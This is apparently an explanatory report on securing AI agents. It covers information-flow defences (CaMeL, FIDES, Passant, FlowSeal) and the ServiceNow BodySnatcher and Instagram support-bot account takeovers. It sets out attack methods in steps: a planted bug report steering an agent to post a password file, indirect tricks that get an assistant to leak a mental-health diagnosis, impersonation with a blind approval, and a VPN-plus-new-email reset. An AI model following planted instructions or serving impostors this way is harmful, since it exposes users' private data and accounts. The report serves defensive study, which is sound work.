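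All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in the main test worked this way. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, and having the software reject any instruction that contains a tool's output. After this change, no attack succeeded on any of the five models. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, from 73.2 to 66.0 percent, while Fable 5's stayed the same.

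Tallam and Miller describe a subtler leak. If a secret number sets how many times a program fetches a web page, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits, even though no message contains it. They recommend limiting loops that depend on confidential data.

### Information-flow control

CaMeL's record of each value's source and permitted readers is an example of information-flow control. This method labels data, keeps the labels attached as software combines the data, and blocks any action that would send data somewhere not permitted by its label. It suits the case of the staff member with 200 accounts because it restricts where records can go, even if the person is entitled to read them.

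Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a system from Microsoft named FIDES. It gives data two kinds of label, one for whether the source is trustworthy and one for how confidential the data is. If an agent combines trusted and untrusted text, the result is untrusted. A confidentiality label can be a simple choice between public and secret, or a list of people who may read the data. For two documents *A* and *B*, the readers of the combined text are the people on both lists:

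readers(*A* + *B*) = readers(*A*) ∩ readers(*B*)

If Ana and Ben may read a complaint, and Ben and Chloe may read a refund report, only Ben may read a summary of both.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains how this would stop an attack on an agent that answers bug reports on a public website. A stranger submits a report that instructs the agent to open a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. The report is labeled untrusted and public. The agent follows the instruction and opens the file, which is labeled private, so everything in the agent's input now counts as private. When the agent tries to post a comment, the software blocks the call because the comment tool accepts only public data. A similar rule would have blocked the Supabase attack by preventing the assistant from copying the tokens into a ticket that the attacker could read.

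The agent doesn't have to recognise the attack, but it may be unable to do useful work. Once it has read one untrusted report, for the rest of the run it can't use any tool that rejects untrusted input, unless the developer removes the report from the agent's input. FIDES can avoid this by hiding the report in a variable and having a separate model, without tools, answer a narrow question about it. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", an attacker may be able to cause a wrong answer but can't insert an instruction into it.

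With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues report that, with its policies in force, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more when both used o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. The advantage seems to come from hiding untrusted text before it causes tools to be blocked. Without the policies, FIDES's added mechanisms reduced completed tasks by 6.3 percent.

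Lahjouji and Colaco's survey recommends information-flow control to developers who can adopt only one advanced protection. In their comparison, it was the only mechanism that covered both inferences drawn over a whole session and leaks from combining harmless pieces of data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats it as a supplement to least privilege. The paper also warns that cautious labels can stop an agent from following outside documentation or releasing data that its user wants to share. It suggests accepting digitally signed instructions from known sources, which would let an agent use a software maker's manual without trusting every web page.

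### Flow rules inside the database

An analyst's assistant is difficult to restrict with ordinary permissions, because it may need all 10,000 records to calculate an average. Summers and Wu (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, propose rules about what a query may do with the records it reads. In the notation of the earlier paper *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, a rule for the shop could look like this:

```text
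POLICY OVER customers
AGG count(distinct id) AS n
CONSTRAINT n >= 3
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

Before a query result reaches the model, the rule removes any row that draws on fewer than three customers. The assistant can use all 10,000 records to report the average spending in each town, but the answer omits any town with only two customers. A query for everyone's address returns nothing, because each row would describe one person.

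Summers and Wu's prototype, Passant, rewrites each query so that the database checks the rule while calculating the answer. Passant limits how rows contribute to the result, whereas LangShield, which also rewrites queries, limits which rows a query can read. Other rules could stop one customer's records from reaching an agent that serves another, or prevent a doctor from joining two sets of patient data without a record of consent.

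Tracing every query result back to its source records with existing methods slows queries by between 20 percent and a factor of 10,000. Passant does not store the full trace, and it added almost no delay on five database systems, including PostgreSQL and Microsoft's SQL Server. Summers and Wu compared Passant with language models that were asked whether query results complied with the rules. Passant was always correct and orders of magnitude faster.

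The prototype checks each query separately, which leaves a well-known gap in rules about averages and totals. An attacker could ask for the total spending of four customers, then of three of them, and subtract to find what the fourth spent, even though both queries satisfy the rule. Summers and Wu leave for future work both policies that cover a series of an agent's actions and some kinds of query, such as those that depend on a record being absent.

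### Permitted data sent to the wrong person

A personal assistant may give information to someone who should not have it even when permissions are correct and labels are accurate. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) show that this can happen without prompt injection. In one of their scenarios, Jane's assistant knows the mental health diagnosis of a man named Mark, and Mark's ex-wife Emily wants it.

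Emily can't get information about Mark's health by asking directly, because the assistant's instructions require it to get Mark's consent before sharing it. Instead, she creates a shared document with a blank section for Jane's professional notes. The assistant treats this as ordinary teamwork and writes about Mark's health. In another attack, Emily gives the assistant a list of true and false statements about Mark and asks it to tidy the list. She can tell which statements are true because the assistant refuses to delete them.

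Shim and colleagues tried three such attacks on detailed consent instructions that an automated search had developed. Earlier attacks had extracted 1.9 to 3.0 percent of the sensitive items, but the new ones extracted 43.8 to 75.6 percent. The assistant applied its consent rules only when it recognised a request for information, and the attackers avoided making one.

The researchers' defence, FlowSeal, intercepts every attempt to write or share something, whether or not the assistant detects a privacy issue. It labels each sensitive record with its owner and checks whether the owner has permitted the destination. This reduced leakage to between 0 and 3.3 percent across eight attacks. The assistant completed 72.4 percent of its legitimate tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9 percent with the best of the other defences. In a test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the tidying attack leaked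 34.7 percent of items past an existing defence and none past FlowSeal.

FlowSeal still uses a language model to judge whether a proposed message reveals a protected record in different words. But this model isn't given the conversation, so a persuasive story is unlikely to influence it. The defence also relies on the application to identify the person it is communicating with. If the company's records link Mark's account to Emily's email address, sending her the diagnosis will pass every check.

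### Who writes the rules and approves exceptions

All these designs need someone to decide what is permitted. Tallam and Miller warn that a large organisation may have hundreds of tools, each with its own policy code, and that the rules will become inconsistent and hard to check. Forgetting a rule can also expose data without any warning. In Microsoft's version of FIDES, a data source without a label counts as trusted and public, so an unlabelled private file could go straight into a public comment. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should change this default.

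Tallam and Miller recommend keeping the rules in one place, in a language designed for access policies, and reusing common ones such as "share only within the company". Shared rules are easier to audit, though a mistake in one affects every tool that uses it. Progent reduces the work of writing rules by having a model draft them, but someone still has to catch drafts that allow too much.

This may be easier than it sounds for customer service, because a parcel assistant has only a few jobs and the shop already has to decide who may see an order when it builds its website. It is harder for a general office agent. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a basic conflict between giving such an agent enough access to work well and restricting it to what each task needs. CaMeL's low completion rates on AgentDyn show that this conflict arises in practice.

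Developers often resolve doubtful cases by asking the user, but as Supabase warned, people get tired of approving requests. Tallam and Miller suggest three levels of checking. An agent could read non-sensitive data without approval, ask for a quick confirmation before making changes within the user's own files, and require stronger proof of identity before sending anything outside or doing something irreversible. They have not tested this scheme on CaMeL.

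Progent provides some evidence that approvals can be rare. Only 6 percent of the rule changes in its AgentDojo tests gave the agent more power and therefore needed approval. Each request concerns a specific new power, but the user may still make a bad decision, particularly if the planted text has given them a believable reason to say yes.

### How widely organisations use these controls

There is little evidence on how many organisations use these controls. Microsoft stated in May 2026 that most agents in production relied on either a defensive system prompt or a home-made list of permitted actions. It gave no figures, and it made the statement at the start of an article promoting its own alternative. Neo4j's *From Identity Vacuum to Identity Driven Access Control* claims that most MCP servers do not distinguish between users by default. Neo4j also sells a product that addresses the problem,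 and a default setting does not show how companies configure their servers.

Lahjouji and Colaco cite a survey that found developers had released the great majority of data agents without explicit safety mechanisms. The survey is better evidence because it does not come from a vendor. But it counts systems rather than the organisations using them, and a company may have added its own restrictions before connecting an agent to customer records.

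The simple controls are already available. Microsoft, Oracle and Neo4j all document ways to pass a user's identity to the database, and administrators have long been able to create read-only logins. The more elaborate designs are newer. Microsoft added FIDES to its agent-building software in May 2026 as an experimental feature that developers have to turn on.

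## Assistants that accept a false identity (2025 to 2026)

Restricted logins and row-level policies protect customers only if the application identifies the user correctly. If it mistakes an attacker for an administrator, the database applies the administrator's rights and every check passes. A researcher demonstrated this on ServiceNow's business software in 2025. In 2026, attackers used a support chatbot to take over Instagram accounts for more than six weeks.

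### Three ways to get identity wrong

Suppose someone pretending to be Priya tells the online shop's chatbot that they can no longer open their old email and would like a new email address on the account. The shop can make three different mistakes.

The model may accept a false claim of identity. This matters when the shop relies on the model to verify identity, for example through an instruction in the system prompt to confirm who the customer is before changing anything. The attacker then needs a believable story, or just a bare statement like the one that made the job board's chatbot look up user 2.

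The software around the model may accept a weak identifier, one that other people can know or copy, such as an email address or a person's apparent location. If the application opens a session in Priya's name because someone typed her email address, the model receives a false identity from the source it has most reason to trust, so a more sceptical model would not help.

A tool such as `change_email(account, new_address)` might change the email address on any account without checking that the person making the request owns it.

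An attack may succeed through only one of these mistakes, and each needs its own fix. Training can make a model less likely to accept a false identity, but it cannot strengthen a weak login or add a missing check to a tool.

### BodySnatcher in ServiceNow

Large organisations use ServiceNow's software for internal services such as ordering equipment and reporting IT problems. In October 2025, Aaron Costello, chief of security research at AppOmni, found that an outsider who knew an administrator's email address could act as that administrator through ServiceNow's chatbot interface. AppOmni, which sells security products for ServiceNow customers, named the flaw BodySnatcher.

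ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, matches each message to a workflow that a developer has written in advance, such as filing a ticket. Employees can use it from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow, so the software has to establish whether a message comes from an approved integration and which employee wrote it. It can verify the integration with a fixed secret, which works like a password. It can identify the employee with a feature called auto-linking, which matches the outside user to a ServiceNow account.

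When ServiceNow added AI agents, it supplied new connections for them, and both checks on those connections were weak. Every customer's system had the same secret, so anyone who learned it could use it against any organisation where the connections were active. Auto-linking then required only an email address. An attacker who supplied the secret and an administrator's address could act as that administrator for the rest of the conversation. This bypassed the organisation's usual login protections, including multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone).

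Costello's demonstration ended with full control of a ServiceNow system:

1. The attacker sends a message through the public chatbot interface, with the shared secret and an administrator's email address. ServiceNow treats the sender as the administrator.
2. The message starts an internal workflow for running AI agents and selects an example agent that ServiceNow had shipped with the product. This agent can create records in any table.
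3. The attacker tells the agent to create a new user and give that user the administrator role.
4. The agent asks for confirmation before each change. The attacker cannot see the questions, because replies go to a preset address, but waits about ten seconds and sends an approval anyway.
5. The attacker sets a password for the new account through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logs in.

The surrounding software had already wrongly identified the attacker as an administrator, and administrators are allowed to create users, so the attacker did not need to persuade the model. Training on the instruction hierarchy would not have helped, because the request did not conflict with any higher-ranking instruction. A check of the user's permissions would not have helped either, because the impersonated administrator had the required permissions. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026),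 the flaw's entry in the public vulnerability list, the attacker could take any action "the impersonated user is entitled to perform".

### What the AI agent added

Costello thinks the shared secret and the weak linking would have been a fairly minor problem without the agent. An attacker could have sent a human support worker a message that seemed to come from an administrator, perhaps asking for a new account for a contractor. But the attacker would not have seen the reply, and the worker might have become suspicious or telephoned the real administrator. With the AI agent, a forged message was enough because the agent could create the account itself.

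An attacker could also repeat the attack without studying each target, because the example agent and the administrator role had the same identifiers in every customer's system. Costello found that any active agent would run if the supposed user had the necessary permissions, even if nobody had deployed it to a chat channel, so an organisation could be exposed through an agent that none of its employees had ever used. Many people had believed that an AI agent could run only after such a deployment.

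The confirmation step failed because whoever impersonated the administrator to make the request could also approve it, and other agents can fail for the same reason. ServiceNow had set the agent's tool to wait for a person's approval, a standard precaution, but the approval came through the same conversation as the request. A prompt on the real administrator's phone would have stopped the attack and alerted the administrator to it.

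The vulnerability list classifies BodySnatcher as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", not as a failure of authentication. This fits the example agent, which had far more privileges than it needed. Giving the agent fewer privileges would have limited the damage, but the attacker could still have impersonated anyone whose email address they knew.

AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reports that a week later ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts and gave updates to customers who run their own. ServiceNow replaced the secret and removed the example agent. The flaw became public in January 2026 with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. On January 14 the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded its exploitation as "none", meaning it knew of no attacks, although an intruder acting as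 a real administrator might have been hard to spot in the logs.

AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. The company has a product to sell, but the potential damage was large, since a ServiceNow administrator may be able to reach employees' health records and social security numbers. Costello warns that ServiceNow's fixes do not protect customers who have built similar connections of their own. Costello mainly advises requiring multi-factor authentication whenever the software links an outside user to an account. This involves both changing the setting and having the script that links the accounts carry out the check. Costello also recommends reviewing new agents before release and switching off unused ones.

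Willing (2026) concludes more generally, in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*, that a shared credential or a flawed linking mechanism can turn an agent into an attacker's proxy. The Instagram takeovers began three months after that article, and the attackers did not need a shared credential.

### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026 Meta announced an AI support assistant for all Facebook and Instagram accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that the assistant could reset passwords and do other important account maintenance, and that Meta advertised it with the words "Solutions, not just suggestions". Many users would have welcomed the help. Recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticket system, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026).

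Videos shared by hackers showed how to use the assistant to steal an account. The attacker first used a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in or near the owner's home town. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Hijacked Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI Support Chatbot* explains that this reduced the risk of setting off Instagram's automatic protections. The attacker then asked for a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. In a few short sentences, they gave the account's username and asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address, which they said was theirs.

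The assistant sent a one-time code to the new address. The attacker read the code, entered it and chose a new password.

The code proved only that the person could read email at the address they had just typed, although it made the conversation look like a normal security check. It would have been evidence that the person owned the account if Instagram had sent it to an address already on the account. A shop function that takes the customer's email address from the conversation has the same flaw.

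The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists April 17 as the date of the breach and May 31, 44 days later, as the date Meta discovered it. Word of the method began to spread on several Telegram channels the same day. Meta has not explained how it found out, but the timing suggests that it learned of the breach from public posts rather than from its own monitoring. The method may be older than the official breach date. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) cites Telegram messages, seen by 404 Media, that describe the flaw as already several months old.

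The attackers took over the dormant account of the Obama White House and the account of John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force, and posted pro-Iranian images on them. They also attacked the accounts of the cosmetics retailer Sephora and Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher formerly at Meta, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026). Other attackers wanted money and took short usernames, which are valuable. They claimed that these usernames were worth more than half a million dollars.

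Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone said on Monday, June 1, that the company had fixed the problem. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, more users reported losing their accounts the next day, and people on the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. That might have been true, but these people had a reason to say so even if it was false, because they had stolen accounts to sell and a reputation to protect. Some of the users who reported losses on Tuesday may have only then noticed an earlier theft, and Meta's emergency measures may have locked out others.

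### How many people, and what data

Maine's listing reports 20,225 people affected in total, including 30 in Maine. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, wrote that Meta had notified at least that many people, while SecurityWeek described the 20,225 as potentially affected.

SecurityWeek's wording is closer to Meta's account. Meta reported 37 potentially affected users in Nebraska in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to the state's attorney general. It counted users without two-factor authentication whose password someone had reset through the tool and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta called this an upper bound because some account owners may have reset their own passwords. If it counted the same way elsewhere, 20,225 is a maximum, not a minimum. The listing gives June 19 as the date for notifying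 the people affected, two weeks after Meta filed the figure.

It is also unclear whether the total covers only the United States. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) describes everyone affected as a US user, but Maine's form does not limit the total to the United States. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1 percent of the US population and 67 of the people affected. At that rate, about 6,700 people would be affected nationwide, which suggests that many of the victims live outside the country. The estimate is rough because the attackers preferred certain accounts and may not have chosen them evenly across the country.

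A person who took over an account could see nearly everything in it. Meta's letter lists:

- email addresses and phone numbers
- dates of birth
- posts, photos, videos and profile information
- direct messages
- the history of the account's activity
- connected accounts and linked services.

Meta wrote that it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had looked at. Direct messages are probably the most serious item, because they also contain what other people wrote in private. The total does not include those people, and two-factor authentication on their own accounts would not have protected what they wrote.

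### Two-factor authentication and Meta's repairs

Two-factor authentication protected accounts even when the attacker had reset the password. Meta wrote that the intruder could log in only if the owner had not turned it on, and the hackers who released one of the videos also said their method failed against accounts that used it. Krebs on Security concludes that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have blocked the attack.

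In an early report, Tangermann wrote the opposite, that changing the email address let the hackers complete two-factor authentication. This claim may have come from confusion between two kinds of code. The assistant sent a recovery code to the attacker's email address, but a login code would have gone to the owner's phone. Meta and the hackers had very different interests, so their agreement on this point makes the later account more convincing.

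Two-factor authentication would not have stopped BodySnatcher, because the attacker entered through the chatbot interface and never reached the page that asks for a second factor. On Instagram, the attacker still had to log in normally after the reset.

On the day it discovered the attacks, Meta switched off the assistant, removed the faulty code and cancelled every reset link the code had produced. It put all potentially affected accounts behind a mandatory security check and told their owners to choose new passwords. It promised that, before relaunching the tool, it would make the recovery software check any email address against the information already on the account. It also began reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

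### A tricked chatbot or a missing check

Most press reports blamed the chatbot. Gizmodo wrote that hackers had "tricked" it, and other outlets wrote that it gave them access because they asked. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to persuasion.

Meta instead blamed a bug in "a separate code path" and wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". According to Meta, the bug kept the system from checking whether the email address belonged to the account. The system should have rejected an unfamiliar address, but sent it a password reset link.

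The press described a model that accepted a false claim, and Meta described a tool that acted without checking ownership. Both accounts could be true, since the assistant may have accepted the attacker's claim and passed the new address to software that should have refused it.

Several facts would help to settle how much each failure contributed, but Meta's letter does not include them.

| Evidence | If the model's judgment failed | If only the code failed |
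|---|---|---|
| The assistant's instructions | They told the model to confirm ownership before asking for a reset | They told the model to pass on whatever address the user gave |
| Logs of the conversations | The model refused some requests until the attacker reworded them | The same plain request worked almost every time |
| The design of the recovery software | It relied on the model's decision | It was supposed to compare the address with the account, but did not |
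| A test of the recovery software without the model | It accepts any address, as designed | It accepts any address because of a bug |

An investigator would need the design documents as well as the test in the last row, because the software would behave the same way under both explanations. The documents could show whether Meta's engineers had meant the code or the model to do the checking.

The public evidence favours Meta's explanation, at least in part. The message in 404 Media's video was short and contained no argument, invented emergency or fake system note. Its only deception was to claim that the account and the new address belonged to the same person. If the model was instructed to refuse such requests, the instruction worked very poorly. It seems more likely that Meta expected the software behind the model to catch them. Willison (2026) reached a similar view on June 1, before Meta's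 letter. He wrote that the attack hardly counted as prompt injection and that Meta should not have connected a support bot to a process that allowed a takeover in one step.

Meta's statement that the tool worked properly is still hard to accept as a description of the whole system. It is true only if "the tool" means the part that talks to the user, not the part that sends the link. Meta chose to connect the two, and a user who lost an account has no reason to care which one contained the bug. Meta was also promoting AI support to every user of both platforms, so it had an interest in presenting the breach as an ordinary programming error.

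The attackers' use of VPNs suggests that Instagram may also have relied on location, which is a weak identifier. If Instagram applied weaker checks to requests from the owner's usual area, it was treating location as partial evidence of identity, although anyone can buy a VPN service and appear to be somewhere else. The published accounts do not say whether the method also worked without a VPN, so it is unknown how much location mattered.

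A working check in the code would have stopped the takeovers whether the model or the code was at fault, so the cause matters less for prevention than the argument might suggest. If the model was at fault, Meta could train it to reject doubtful claims more often or give it stricter instructions, but some false claims would still get through, and attackers could keep trying. If the code was at fault, a stricter model might have hidden the bug for longer without removing it.

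The explanations have different consequences for other companies. If the cause was a persuadable model, a company might think itself safe because its own model is better. If the cause was a missing check, the company has to test its recovery software directly, because polite conversations in the chat window might not reveal the problem. It should also test the tools its human staff use. Goldin's comparison with human support workers is useful because a check in the code also protects an account when an attacker deceives an employee.

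### Regulators and the courts

Meta reported the breach to the attorneys general of several states, including Maine, Nebraska and Vermont. Meta wrote these notices itself, and publishing one does not mean that a state has accepted Meta's explanation or found the company at fault. According to Maine's listing, Meta did not offer the victims identity theft protection.

State officials had complained about stolen accounts well before the assistant existed. In March 2024, 41 attorneys general asked Meta to act immediately on what they called a dramatic increase in account takeovers and lockouts on Facebook and Instagram (Dissent, 2024, *41 State Attorneys General tell Meta to do better*). They wanted Meta to prevent more takeovers and help more victims recover their accounts.

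A federal lawsuit in San Francisco concerns the second of these demands. A group of Facebook users sued Meta for failing to help them recover hacked accounts. In January 2026 Judge William Orrick dismissed their claims but let them refile with more detail, and he rejected Meta's argument that its terms of service ruled out every claim (MLex, *Claims Meta illegally failed to help hacked Facebook users given weight*, 2026). In July the judge indicated that the revised claims were likely to go forward (Yuan, *Claims against Meta over account hacking likely to go forward*, 2026).

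The lawsuit is not about the AI assistant, and a ruling that Meta must help locked-out users would not decide whether it is liable for helping impostors. But the two problems are closely connected, because stricter recovery checks may stop more thieves but leave more owners locked out. An assistant that answers immediately seems to solve the problem of lockouts, which may be why Meta gave it so much power.

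### How to build account recovery

Account recovery is harder to secure than looking up an order. A parcel-tracking tool can take the customer's ID from the signed-in session, so the model cannot change it. A person who has forgotten their password has no session, and anyone can type a username. The software needs other evidence that the person owns the account, and that evidence should not come from the conversation.

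A good place to start is the definition of the tool. Compare two functions that a developer might give the model:

```text
send_reset(username, email_address)
start_recovery(username)
```

The first function lets the model choose where the link goes, so the developer must remember to check the address inside the function. The second doesn't accept an address, so even a model that an impostor has fully deceived can only start the process, and the link goes to the real owner.

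Recovery could then work like this:

1. The user tells the assistant that they cannot log in, and the model calls `start_recovery` with the username.
2. Ordinary software finds the email address or phone number already on the account and sends a reset link there. It does not show the link or the full address to the model.
3. The user opens the link and chooses a new password on a normal web page, outside the conversation.
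4. If the account has two-factor authentication, the software still asks for the second factor.
5. The software notifies the account's other contacts, so that an owner who did not ask for the reset can object.

The assistant should give the same reply whether or not the account exists, so that an attacker can't use its replies to find out who has an account. The company should also limit how many resets one person can start, because even harmless reset links could flood an owner's inbox and eventually lead the owner to click a fake one.

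Meta plans a slightly different repair. The user may still supply an address, but the software will check it against the account before sending anything. This is also safe if the check works every time. Leaving the address out of the tool's inputs is simpler, because then there is no check that a programmer could forget to write.

The same protection has to cover any tool that changes an account's contact details. Otherwise an attacker can change the address first and then ask for an ordinary reset, as in Pedro and colleagues' attack on the job board. The Instagram videos also began with a request to link a new address. The software should require proof through an existing contact before adding another, and send a warning about the change to the old address.

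A similar rule is needed to prevent attacks like BodySnatcher. Software can use an email address to identify the account someone wants to use, but it should then ask the account's owner for proof, such as a code from an authenticator app. Before an agent does something powerful, such as creating an administrator, the software should also ask the owner for approval through a separate channel.

The most difficult case is a user who has lost access to all the contact details on file, perhaps because they changed their phone number and an old employer closed their email account. Even if this person is telling the truth, their message may look exactly like an attacker's. The software can check other evidence, such as a backup code or a device on which they are still signed in. If there is none, the company can pass the case to trained staff, send warnings to the old contacts, and wait several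 days before changing anything.

The assistant can still help such a person by explaining the options, collecting the details and opening a case. But the wait will annoy honest users, who may be losing business while their account is locked, and some will never be able to prove that the account is theirs. A company can reduce the number of users in that position by asking people to add a second contact or save backup codes while they are still signed in.
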